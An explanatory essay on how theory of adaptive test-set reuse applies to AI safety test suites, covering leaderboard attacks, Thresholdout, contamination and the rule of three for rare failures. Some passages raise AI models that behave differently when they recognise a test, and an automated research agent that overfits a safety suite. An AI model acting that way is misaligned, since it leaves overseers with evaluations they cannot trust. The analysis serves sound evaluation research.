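# Where adaptive data analysis fails as a model of AI safety testing

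## What does the theory of test-set reuse predict for a safety test?

Adaptive data analysis, a field between statistics and theoretical computer science, studies how far people can trust their conclusions when they reuse one set of data and let each result shape what they try next. The field took its present form in 2014 and 2015. Its early examples were scientific findings that later proved false and online competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictive models.

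AI developers now do something that looks similar. Before releasing a model, a developer runs it through a safety test suite, a fixed set of scenarios that check for harmful behavior. One scenario might give the model a chance to hide a mistake from its operator, and another might include a request for help with a weapon. When the model does badly, the developer changes something and runs the suite again. People often use the theory to argue that the suite must lose its value as it is reused. Whether that argument holds depends on what the theory proves and what it assumes.

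### The holdout and the statistical query

A machine-learning model can do very well on the examples it learns from while doing badly on everything else. Developers therefore keep some data, called the holdout, out of training and use it only to estimate how the model will do on new cases. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that the whole field "turns on one simple trick", the split between training data and test data. The model can't have been fitted to the quirks of data it wasn't trained on, so its score on the holdout is a fair guide to its score on similar cases. Yarin Gal, in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, counts the split among the basic rules of evaluation, for safety as much as for performance.

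The theory treats each question an analyst asks of the data as a statistical query, a concept the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) defines a statistical query as a function that assigns a value to every possible case, together with a tolerance. The true answer is the function's average over the population that generates the data, and any reply within the tolerance of that average counts as correct. For a safety test, the function is 1 on a scenario where the model behaves harmfully and 0 otherwise. Its average over all the cases the model would meet in deployment is the failure rate, p. Nobody can observe p directly, so the developer estimates it as the fraction of scenarios in the test suite that the model fails.

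In an invented example, a developer draws a suite of 2,000 scenarios at random from the cases the model would meet in deployment and reuses it over 100 rounds. In each round, the developer tests a model, reacts to the result and produces the next model. By Hoeffding's inequality, the fraction measured on the first use is within 3.0 percentage points of p with 95% probability. This error comes only from the random choice of scenarios.

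### Queries fixed in advance

Suppose the developer had prepared all 100 model versions before looking at a single result. More versions mean more chances for one of the scores to mislead. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on competition leaderboards, give the usual bound. For k models and n test items, the probability that any of the k scores misses its true value by more than ε is at most

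2k · exp(−2ε²n).

The exponential comes from averaging over n independent items. The factor k comes from adding up the chances of k separate mishaps. Setting the expression to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(40k) / 2n ).

The error depends on the number of models only through a logarithm, so theorists describe it as being of order √(log k / n). In the example, the guaranteed error rises from 3.0 points for one model to 4.6 points for 100 and 5.7 points for 10,000. The guaranteed error therefore grows slowly with the number of models tested on one suite, provided that nobody looks at the results until the end.

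### What feedback does to the guarantee

That proof requires the models to be independent of the test items, and developers break this condition as soon as they react to a score. Adaptive reuse means testing again on the same data after earlier results have influenced what comes next. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) gives the example of a competition team that changes its model after seeing a holdout score. The model then depends on the holdout, so the public score can rise while true performance stays the same. Hardt also describes a company that keeps testing improvements on an internal benchmark before deploying them, which is close to the case of a safety suite. Smith and Ullman (2025) state more generally in their lecture notes, *Adaptive Data Analysis*, that the guarantees no longer hold once the method and the sample are correlated.

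Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject matter. For example, the target could be a test of 2,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are secret, run by an organiser who will reveal the score of any list of guesses.

The attacker flips a coin to generate 100 lists of guesses for the 2,000 questions. Each list gets about 1,000 right, give or take 22 or so. The attacker submits all the lists and discards those that score below half. Around 50 lists remain, and by luck alone they average about 1,018 correct answers, or 50.9%. The attacker then takes the majority vote of these lists on each question. Voting combines their small advantages, so the final list gets about 55% of the questions right. It would still have only a 50% chance of getting any new question right.

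Blum and Hardt prove that the gap between the reported score and the true one grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of random lists and n is the number of questions. On the same 2,000 questions, the vote scores roughly 66% with 1,000 lists and roughly 90% with 10,000. Over that range, the bound for models fixed in advance rises only from 5.1 points to 5.7, because it depends on the logarithm of k. Blum and Hardt also ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. Under the scoring method used by Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, the public score was strongly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

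Only the last step of the attack is adaptive, since the attacker wrote every list but the final one before seeing any score. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about an older attack of this type. Even one step of feedback is enough to change the number of test items an analyst needs from something proportional to log k to something proportional to k. At 100 rounds, though, the damage is modest. The vote gains 5 points, hardly more than the 4.6 points that the fixed-in-advance bound already allows for. Reversing the bad lists instead of discarding them brings the gain to about 7 points. The expression √(k/n) equals 0.22 for the example, but it gives a rate of growth and leaves out the constant in front, so it does not predict a 22-point error.

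An analyst can also overfit a holdout without intending to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a fairly ordinary procedure. They generated a training set and a holdout of 10,000 cases each. Every case had 10,000 random attributes and a randomly assigned label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, checked each correlation against the holdout, kept the ones that agreed, and combined the strongest 500. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout. Checking findings against held-out data is normally good practice, but here it inflated the score because the analyst checked attribute by attribute and then scored the combination on the same holdout.

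The standard remedy is to use fresh data for every round. Splitting the 2,000 scenarios into 100 batches of 20 would make each result valid but nearly useless, because the results across all 100 rounds would be guaranteed only to within 46 percentage points.

### Thresholdout: answering with noise

The holdout paper by Dwork and colleagues offers two better remedies. An analyst can overfit to the holdout only by learning something about the particular items in it, so one remedy adds noise to the answers the analyst receives and the other shortens them.

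The blurring relies on differential privacy, which computer scientists devised to protect people's records in a database. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any single record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. (This ε measures privacy, not the error above.) The algorithm typically adds random noise to its answers, so readers can learn about the database as a whole but almost nothing about any one record.

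Statistical validity needs the same thing. If the answers barely depend on any single test item, neither does the next query, which the analyst builds from those answers. Nothing the analyst does with the answers afterwards can undo the protection, and it weakens only gradually as private answers accumulate. According to the earlier paper by Dwork and colleagues, the analyst can therefore proceed almost as if someone had drawn the data after the analyst made every decision.

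Thresholdout is the algorithm that puts this to work. It stands between the analyst and the holdout and handles each query as follows.

1. It computes the average of the query on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it has added some noise, it returns the training average. The analyst already had that number, so the only news is that the holdout agrees.
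3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise and deducts one unit from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The holdout therefore reveals real information only when it is used to correct an analyst who has overfitted to the training data. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries can be exponential in n so long as the number of such corrections stays below roughly n². In their simulation, the analyst was no longer misled by using the recipe that had produced 63%, and the reported accuracy stayed within their chosen threshold of about 4 points from the true accuracy.

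The proof requires a much larger test set than the simulation. For 100 queries, an error of at most 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one correction, the theorem by Dwork and colleagues requires about 1.4 million test items. They do not offer its constants for direct use, and their simulation ran with less noise than the proof requires. Still, anyone who cites the theorem to support a suite of 2,000 scenarios is relying on its general form, because its numerical guarantee does not apply to a suite that small.

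### SparseValidate: answering in few bits

The other remedy, known as the description-length argument, needs no noise. Three yes-or-no answers can come out in only eight ways, and the analyst's method determines the next query in each case. The next query is therefore one of eight that could have been written down in advance, so the simple bound for fixed queries applies with eight in place of one. In general, if any fixed query has probability β of giving a misleading result, and the answers so far could have come out in N different ways, the next query gives a misleading result with probability at most N · β.

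SparseValidate exploits this. The analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout data, such as whether a model's accuracy on it exceeds some level, and receives a one-bit answer. The algorithm limits the total number of questions and, separately, how often the rarer answer may occur. The second limit matters more, because a long run of identical answers with a few exceptions can occur in far fewer ways than an arbitrary sequence of the same length.

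The argument gives the figures below for the running example. Each is the largest gap between the measured and true failure rates across all 100 rounds, with 95% confidence.

| What the developer learns in each round | Model versions that could ever arise | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 100 versions exist | 100 | 4.6 points |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 100 | 4.6 points |
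| Pass or fail, stopping at the fifth pass | about 79 million | 7.4 points |
| Pass or fail, without restriction | about 10³⁰ | 13.5 points |
| The exact score | about 10³²⁷ | 43 points |

In the second row, the developer learns only whether each model passed and stops at the first pass. Every earlier result is a fail, so the sequence of models is effectively fixed in advance, and adaptivity does not weaken the guarantee. With exact scores, the theory guarantees only that the error is at most 43 points, which is close to no guarantee. Most of the gap between the two guarantees may never appear in practice, because both are upper bounds on the error, and the voting attack, which uses exact scores, reaches only 5 to 7 points in 100 rounds.

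Blum and Hardt use the same counting argument for their leaderboard algorithm, the Ladder. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, so most submissions produce no new information. The error on the best score so far therefore grows only with a power of log k, whatever strategy the participants use.

### Limits that apply to every method

In the worst case, no computationally efficient method allows unlimited reuse of a test set. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that such a method cannot accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries from n test items. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers this limit to about n². Adding noise to each answer already achieves roughly n², so no efficient method can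 do much better in the worst case.

The proofs build an analyst who reconstructs the test set. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the analyst asks around n² questions, designed with a technique for tracing pirated films in which a distributor watermarks each customer's copy slightly differently to identify whose copy leaked. Accurate answers to the analyst's questions reveal one of the test items. The analyst excludes that item from later questions and repeats the procedure to find another. After nearly n repetitions, only a few items remain unknown, and the analyst can easily ask a question on which so small a sample gives a badly wrong answer.

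This result depends on several assumptions. The method that answers the queries must run in reasonable time. There must be one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as most of modern cryptography also assumes. The data must have enough dimensions that the possible cases vastly outnumber the test items. If the number of dimensions is very large, of order n² in Steinke and Ullman's version, the result holds without the cryptographic assumption, even if the method has unlimited computing power. The proofs also assume that the analyst knows the population perfectly and lacks only the knowledge of which items are in the sample.

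For 2,000 scenarios, n² is four million. A developer with 100 rounds is far below that, and one who scored a thousand model versions a day would take about eleven years to reach it. The lower bounds rule out a test that stays reliable under unlimited adversarial queries, but they imply little about a hundred rounds of ordinary development. Feldman and Steinke (2017) remark in *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* that in many applications the effects of adaptivity are much milder than in the adversarial setting of these proofs.

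### Reading a safety suite as a data set

The theory's terms map almost directly onto safety testing. The scenarios are the data and the developer is the analyst. Each model version is a query, because it determines whether harmful behaviour occurs in each possible scenario. The answer is the fraction of test scenarios that the version fails, which estimates its failure rate p.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) describes a procedure that fits the translation exactly. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, most of which do not work, and a test that catches some of the failures. The developer trains a model using one idea and applies the test at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea at random, until a model passes. The developer gets one-bit feedback, learning only whether each model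 passed or failed the whole suite, and stops at the first pass. According to the second row of the table, the developer can search through 100 ideas this way and rely on the suite as much as if all 100 models had existed beforehand.

Developers face the problem of test-set reuse in safety testing, and they have also adopted the precautions against it. In Anthropic's August 2026 work on automated alignment research, an AI research agent optimises its score on three to five "hill-climbing" safety benchmarks for each type of misbehaviour, while a separate group of benchmarks is held out.

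A safety suite is exhausted when reuse has left a clean pass, meaning a run with no failures, unable to separate models below the tolerated failure rate from models above it. Suppose the developer will tolerate a failure rate of 1%. On first use, a model that fails 2% of the time has less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of getting through 2,000 scenarios without a failure, so a clean pass is very strong evidence against a failure rate that high. Now suppose that many rounds of reacting to results have produced models that handle these 2,000 scenarios but still fail on 2% of all others. Such a model gets a clean pass, and so does one that fails on only 0.5% of other scenarios, so a clean pass no longer shows whether a model is within the 1% limit.

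An insensitive suite could not have separated the models even on its first use. If the tolerated failure rate is one in 100,000, a model that fails ten times as often still has an 82% chance of getting through a new suite of 2,000 scenarios without a failure. Reuse did not cause this weakness. Exhausted and insensitive suites look identical from outside, because a bad model passes both, but they need different remedies. Another 2,000 scenarios of the same kind would restore an exhausted suite but do next to nothing for an insensitive one.

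### Three assumptions

The theory predicts that a test suite becomes unreliable with reuse at a rate that depends mostly on how much each round of testing reveals about it. This prediction relies on assumptions that fit leaderboards much better than safety tests.

The theory treats an additive error on an average as good enough. Its bounds count a three-point error as equally serious whatever the true average is, which is reasonable for a classifier with an accuracy near 80% but not for a safety limit of 1%. The Hoeffding bound allows 3.0 points of error on first use, so it cannot certify that limit, even though a direct calculation shows that the fresh suite would almost always expose a model with a 2% failure rate. Feldman and Steinke partly fix this with a method whose error shrinks as the query becomes less variable, and so is smaller when failures are rare.

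The theory also assumes that test cases and deployment cases come from the same population. Every theorem above assumes independent draws from a distribution and draws a conclusion about the average over that distribution. A model that can tell a test scenario from real use, and behaves differently in each, has a separate failure rate for each setting. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of its failure rate in tests may provide no information about its failure rate in real use.

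Finally, the theory assumes that the analyst sees answers and never the test items. Competition organisers withhold the labels, and Thresholdout lets the analyst query the holdout only through an algorithm. A developer who wants to correct a safety failure usually opens the transcript and reads what the model did. With this itemised feedback, the counting argument no longer gives a useful bound. Even a bare list of which of the 2,000 scenarios the model passed, which reveals much less than the transcripts, can come out in 2²⁰⁰⁰ ways. After one round of such lists, the argument guarantees only that the error is at most 59 points.

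## How quickly do ordinary machine-learning test sets wear out?

The theory's bounds describe the worst that can happen to a reused test set. Before 2019, few people had measured what usually happens, although image-recognition researchers had been tuning their models against the same test sets for most of a decade.

### Two rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs, and a model's task is to name the object in each photograph. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for each collection by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew photographs from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested a decade's worth of published models on the new images.

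Every model did worse on the new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss cancelled out about five years of progress. The models stayed in almost the same order, and the better ones generally lost less, which suggests that the drops did not come from the original tests wearing out. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, so the gap between them grew from 12.8 points to 22.4.

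Recht and colleagues found that each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. Adaptive overfitting should have had the opposite effect. The later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old images, so a larger part of their scores should have been luck with those images, and their lead should have shrunk on new ones. Slightly harder images, by contrast, lower every model's score and can easily lower the weaker models' scores more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the data had shifted. Random sampling error, at about one point, was too small to explain the drop in scores.

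A small change in how images are selected is enough to shift the data this way. For ImageNet, several paid workers looked at each candidate photograph and picked it if they thought it showed the object in question. Recht and colleagues found that models scored 2 points higher on average than on the original test when the new test used the photographs that the most workers had picked, and 12 points lower when it matched the rate at which workers had picked the original images. Both new sets came from the same pool, and the researchers had checked the labels by hand.

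The experiment couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the models' ranking unchanged. Checking for that requires new test items from exactly the same population as the old ones.

### The hidden half of a Kaggle test

Kaggle organisers usually split a competition's test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for both without knowing which items belong to which, and they see only their public score during the competition. The private score, which decides the winner, comes out at the end, so nobody can have adapted to it.

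Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference between the two scores was mostly within 2 points in either direction, and public scores did not tend to be higher. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had a split that wasn't properly random, one had about 4,000 items recorded from only seven people, and the other three had very small test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

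One speech recognition competition had 3,171 items in the public part of its test set, close in size to the 2,000-scenario safety suite in the running example. Participants made 24,263 submissions, and the top tenth did slightly better on the private part than on the public one. With 24,263 submissions, the voting attack would have raised the score of random guessing to about 94% on a yes-or-no test of the same size.

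The study did find traces of overfitting. In many competitions, especially among the top submissions, the two scores differed by more than chance would predict, but only by about a point or less. Deliberately tuning to a leaderboard can cause more overfitting. In a competition on detecting the Higgs boson, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), a team that said it had "played" the public leaderboard by semi-automatically adjusting its parameters dropped from first place to eighth in the final ranking, which was still near the top of nearly 2,000 participants.

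More recent evidence agrees with these results. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) studied hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. In each run they trained 30 models with random settings and picked the best one twice, first by its score on a separate validation set and then by its score on the test set. Across 36,000 models, picking by test score inflated scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and it barely changed the ranking of model designs. On CIFAR-10 the two methods chose the same model nearly half the time. However, the researchers drew all 30 settings before seeing any score, so the experiment tested only the mild case of queries fixed in advance and provides limited evidence about feedback.

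### Why so little damage?

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) argues that reusing a test set does not do much harm because the models tested on it are so alike. The simple bound treats every model as a separate chance of a misleading score. But if two models fail on the same images, a test set that happens to be too easy for one is also too easy for the other, so testing the second adds little risk. Among 66 ImageNet models, a typical pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. The figure would have been 62% if their mistakes had been independent.

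Taking this into account, Mania and colleagues show that a 50,000-image test set can evaluate at least four times as many models with the same accuracy. This gain is small because the guaranteed error depends only on the logarithm of the number of models. They get much larger gains by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, which they acknowledge is only roughly true.

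Another explanation is that researchers aren't trying to overfit the test set. Unlike the random guesses in the voting attack, their models are trained on data by standard methods, and most changes to such a model affect its answers both on and off the test set. Recht and colleagues suggest that these methods may realistically produce few enough models for the ordinary bounds to hold.

The remaining explanation is that leaderboards give researchers little information about the test set. Blum and Hardt pointed out that researchers who respond only to clear improvements on the previous best are in effect running their Ladder algorithm. Recht and colleagues found little evidence in their own data for either this explanation or the limited range of models, and several explanations could be true at once.

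The leaderboard explanation has become weaker as tests have started to report more. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) consider tests with several criteria, which users may weight as they like. A submission far from the best overall can be the best under some weighting, and each such success releases information. They prove that, for k submissions, the number of test items needed grows with log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k.

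Allouah and Duchi also used a variant of the voting attack on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. When the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record, the final submission falsely took first place in 49% of trials on average. The average rose to 95% when the attacker saw a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them. On one benchmark, the rate rose from under 1% to 99%. These attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Still, a safety suite that reports results by type of harm gives this more detailed kind of feedback.

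### Leaked test items

Language models brought a different problem, because their developers train them on huge amounts of internet text that may include the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes for this leakage, also called contamination: files copied from a benchmark's repository, blog posts that discuss the questions, fine-tuning data that resembles the test, and deliberate inclusion. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that a new test is hard to keep out of training data because people soon copy it into forums and other datasets.

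Leakage and adaptive selection both inflate scores. Leakage can do so without any feedback, so if a model has memorised the answers before anyone runs the test, even its first score is wrong. Hiding the test items helps against leakage, but it doesn't prevent adaptive selection, which requires only a series of scores. The ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems, kept 100 tasks private, but its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on them by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Even if nobody had reacted to any of those scores, the bound for 10,000 models on 100 items allows an error of 25 points.

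Leakage can ruin a test immediately. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained versions of BART, a small, outdated language model, on public test sets. One version scored 92% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 81% for the best model on the leaderboard. On a set of legal tasks, it scored 99.9% against 76%. Accidental leakage is less extreme but widespread. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and finds that some models can reproduce complete questions and reference answers even before fine-tuning. Giving no credit for those items changes the models' ranking.

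Developers' reasons for abandoning benchmarks are consistent with this. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects, and it abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed found serious flaws in 59%, such as tests that reject correct solutions. Second, all three of the models OpenAI probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could recall the original bug fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems.

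OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. It then withdrew that recommendation too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because about 30% of the tasks were broken. The broken tasks had been there from the first day, and the memorised fixes came from training data. OpenAI does not cite adaptive reuse as a reason in either case.

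### Choosing the best of many variants

The clearest recent dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which the public compares anonymous answers from two models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

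Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had an uncertainty of around 20 points, so the difference is what chance would produce, and a company that could publish only the higher rating would benefit from it.

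The size of the benefit is disputed. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says that it fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but a technical note from the Arena side, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that their simulation mixes up luck with real differences between variants. A leaderboard is meant to pick out variants that really are better. The objection seems right, and it agrees with the theory, in which the damage from choosing among existing models grows only logarithmically with their number. The Arena also keeps collecting new questions, unlike a fixed suite.

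Singh and colleagues also showed that a developer can raise its score without leaked items or repeated selection. They fine-tuned a model on varying amounts of past Arena conversations and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions scored by an AI judge. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena replied that a fixed set scored by an AI judge isn't the live Arena. Even so, the result suggests a developer who trains on scenarios resembling a safety suite could improve the model's score without making it safer elsewhere.

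### Which protections does a safety suite keep?

A developer who reads the failing transcripts no longer has the protection of limited feedback. Researchers using CIFAR-10 never had it either, since they could download every test image with its label, and most ImageNet papers relied on a validation set that was just as open. Both test sets remained reliable despite repeated use, so seeing the items seems to do little harm by itself, provided that nobody trains on them.

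Fregonara and colleagues' experiment shows how much that condition matters. Choosing settings by the test score mostly raised scores by less than the noise between runs. When they trained models directly on the test items as a check, every design scored 100% on the two image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on the language tasks. A developer who reads transcripts and then changes something general about how the model is trained is close to the harmless case of choosing settings by score, but one who turns the transcripts into training data is much closer to training on the test items.

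Similarity between models is less reassuring here than it was for ImageNet. Successive versions of one model are probably very similar, but that only limits how much their scores can differ by luck, and a fix can target the test items directly. Suppose a model fails 40 of the 2,000 scenarios and a fix teaches it the right behaviour in those 40 and nothing else. The old and new versions would behave alike in practically all of deployment, yet the measured failure rate would drop from 2% to zero.

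Most developers presumably aren't trying to fool their own tests, but an automated research agent that optimises a safety score, like the one Anthropic described in August 2026, could do so without intending to. Its search may be more like the Higgs team's than like ordinary research.

The running example's small test set is also a problem. It has 2,000 items, a fifth of the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues recommend, and their figure comes from competitions, where an error of one point matters far less than it does when the safety limit is 1%.

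## What changes when the test looks for rare failures?

A leaderboard ranks models, so its scores need to be accurate to within a point or two. A safety test often has to establish instead that some kind of failure almost never happens. The theory's guarantees still hold for such a test, but they are too loose to be useful, and a simpler calculation does much better.

### When the error is larger than the limit

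For one model in the running example, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an additive error τ of 3.0 percentage points. That is too large if the developer's limit on the failure rate is 1%, and it is thirty times the limit if the developer tolerates only 0.1%.

Reporting a failure rate of zero for every model, without running the suite, could provide the same guarantee. The reported rate would be within 3.0 points of the truth for any model that fails less than 3% of the time, which probably includes every model the developer would consider releasing.

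With 95% confidence, reducing τ to the size of the limit, 0.1 points, requires about 1.8 million tests for a single model under the same inequality. It requires so many because the bound has to cover every possible failure rate, including 50%, where the measured rate varies most from sample to sample. The standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% but only about 0.03 when p is 0.1%.

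*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) uses this difference. Its algorithm adds noise to each answer in proportion to the standard deviation it measures. By the paper's main theorem, about 520,000 tests are enough to answer 100 adaptive queries about failure rates near 0.1% with an expected error of 0.1 percentage points. However, the algorithm always adds a minimum amount of noise, even if every test gives the same result. For 100 queries on 2,000 tests, this minimum noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, five times the developer's limit.

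### What a clean pass proves

The developer doesn't need to know the failure rate, only whether it is below the limit. A model with failure rate p handles one randomly drawn scenario correctly with probability 1 − p, so it gets through n independent scenarios without a failure with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 2,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.15%, one-twentieth of the 3.0% that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the same result.

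The test catches about 95% of models that fail 0.15% of the time, but this does not mean that 95% of the models that pass have a failure rate below 0.15%. Suppose a developer gives each of 1,000 models its own new suite of 2,000 scenarios. Ten of the models never fail, and the other 990 fail 0.15% of the time. All ten models that never fail will pass, but so will about 50 of the others, so most of the models that pass have the 0.15% failure rate.

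*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the same formula to eight public test suites. A limit of 1% requires 299 prompts, and seven of the suites have at least that many. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000, but the largest suite has only 2,100. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 73% chance of showing no failures on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

Even a limit of 0.1% may be too high for a widely used model. If a service handled 10 million conversations a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

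### What counts as one test

The n in these formulas is the number of independent tests, which can be much smaller than the number of runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to take control of an AI agent that reads it. The attacker made ten attempts in each of 110 environments, and with Anthropic's safeguards switched on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the success rate of such attacks would be below 0.27% with 95% confidence. If the ten attempts in an environment always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 110 independent tests, and the bound would be 2.7%. The right bound is probably in between.

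*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes this problem in AI developers' published results. It covers only one zero or near-zero result per developer, so it can't show how common the problem is. The OpenAI result counts repeated runs of a single task. The Anthropic result counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and the Google Gemini result allows 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task's complexity. None of these counts can simply replace n in the formula.

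The same paper warns that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't say how many tests it ran or how it rounded. Nine failures in 2,000 scenarios would still round to 0%, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.79%, compared with 0.15% for zero failures.

### The price of reuse

Now suppose the developer tests one candidate model after another on the same suite, learns only whether each one fails any test, and stops at the first that fails none. We can work out how much this reuse weakens the suite as a check in three steps.

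1. Every result before the last is a fail, so the sequence of candidates is effectively fixed in advance. If the developer makes some choices at random, the same reasoning applies to each way those choices could turn out.
2. A candidate with a failure rate of p or more gets a clean pass with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−pn).
3. The probability that at least one of k such candidates gets a clean pass is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, or k · e^(−pn).

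Setting the last expression equal to δ, the risk that the developer will accept, gives the number of tests needed:

n = ln(k/δ) / p.

With a limit of 0.1% and a risk of 5%, one candidate needs about 3,000 tests, 100 candidates need about 7,600, and 10,000 candidates need about 12,200. All are far fewer than the 1.8 million tests that Hoeffding's inequality requires to estimate one failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

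Reusing a test suite still weakens its guarantee. If 100 candidates all have a failure rate of 0.15%, each has a 5% chance of a clean pass on 2,000 scenarios. If they also fail on unrelated kinds of cases, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%, and choosing a model that passed would mean choosing a lucky one. If the candidates are nearly identical and fail on the same cases, they pass or fail together, so the chance stays close to 5%. The formula covers both situations, and for 100 candidates and 2,000 tests it raises the guaranteed limit on the failure rate from 0.15% to 0.38%.

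Requiring zero failures also means rejecting many good models. A model that fails 0.01% of the time, a tenth of the limit, has only a 47% chance of passing 7,600 tests without a failure. The developer could instead allow up to five failures, as long as they set this number before the first run. For 100 candidates, the suite would then need about 17,400 tests, but the same model would pass 99% of the time.

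The derivation fails under itemised feedback, because the developer can build the next model around the scenarios that the last one failed.

### Using the suite after a pass

Developers usually want to keep a suite after a model passes, because they will have another model to test a few months later. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automatically tests each new version of a machine-learning model. The system handles keeping a test set after a pass as a separate case. In another setting, developers see every result until the first pass, after which they must supply a new test set and can use the old one while building models.

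If a developer keeps testing on the same set, the next model can depend on which earlier ones passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes the developer's possible choices as a tree that branches on whether each model is approved.

The same formula works if k counts every model in the tree. For a limit of 0.1%, the suite would need about 21,200 tests to cover the 79 million models that could arise in 100 rounds ending at the fifth pass. With no restriction on the number of passes, it would need about 72,300 tests. That is almost ten times as many as when stopping at the first pass, but only 4% of 1.8 million.

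A test needs far fewer examples to check that failures are rare than to estimate a rate precisely. Renggli and colleagues calculate that estimating accuracy to within one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability, takes about 46,000 labelled examples for one model and 157,000 for 32 models with full pass-or-fail feedback. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% by observing zero failures, with the same reliability, would take about 920 tests for one model and 3,100 for 32. This is about a fiftieth as many in both cases, and the ratio widens if the error margin and the failure limit are lowered together.

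### Exhausted or insensitive

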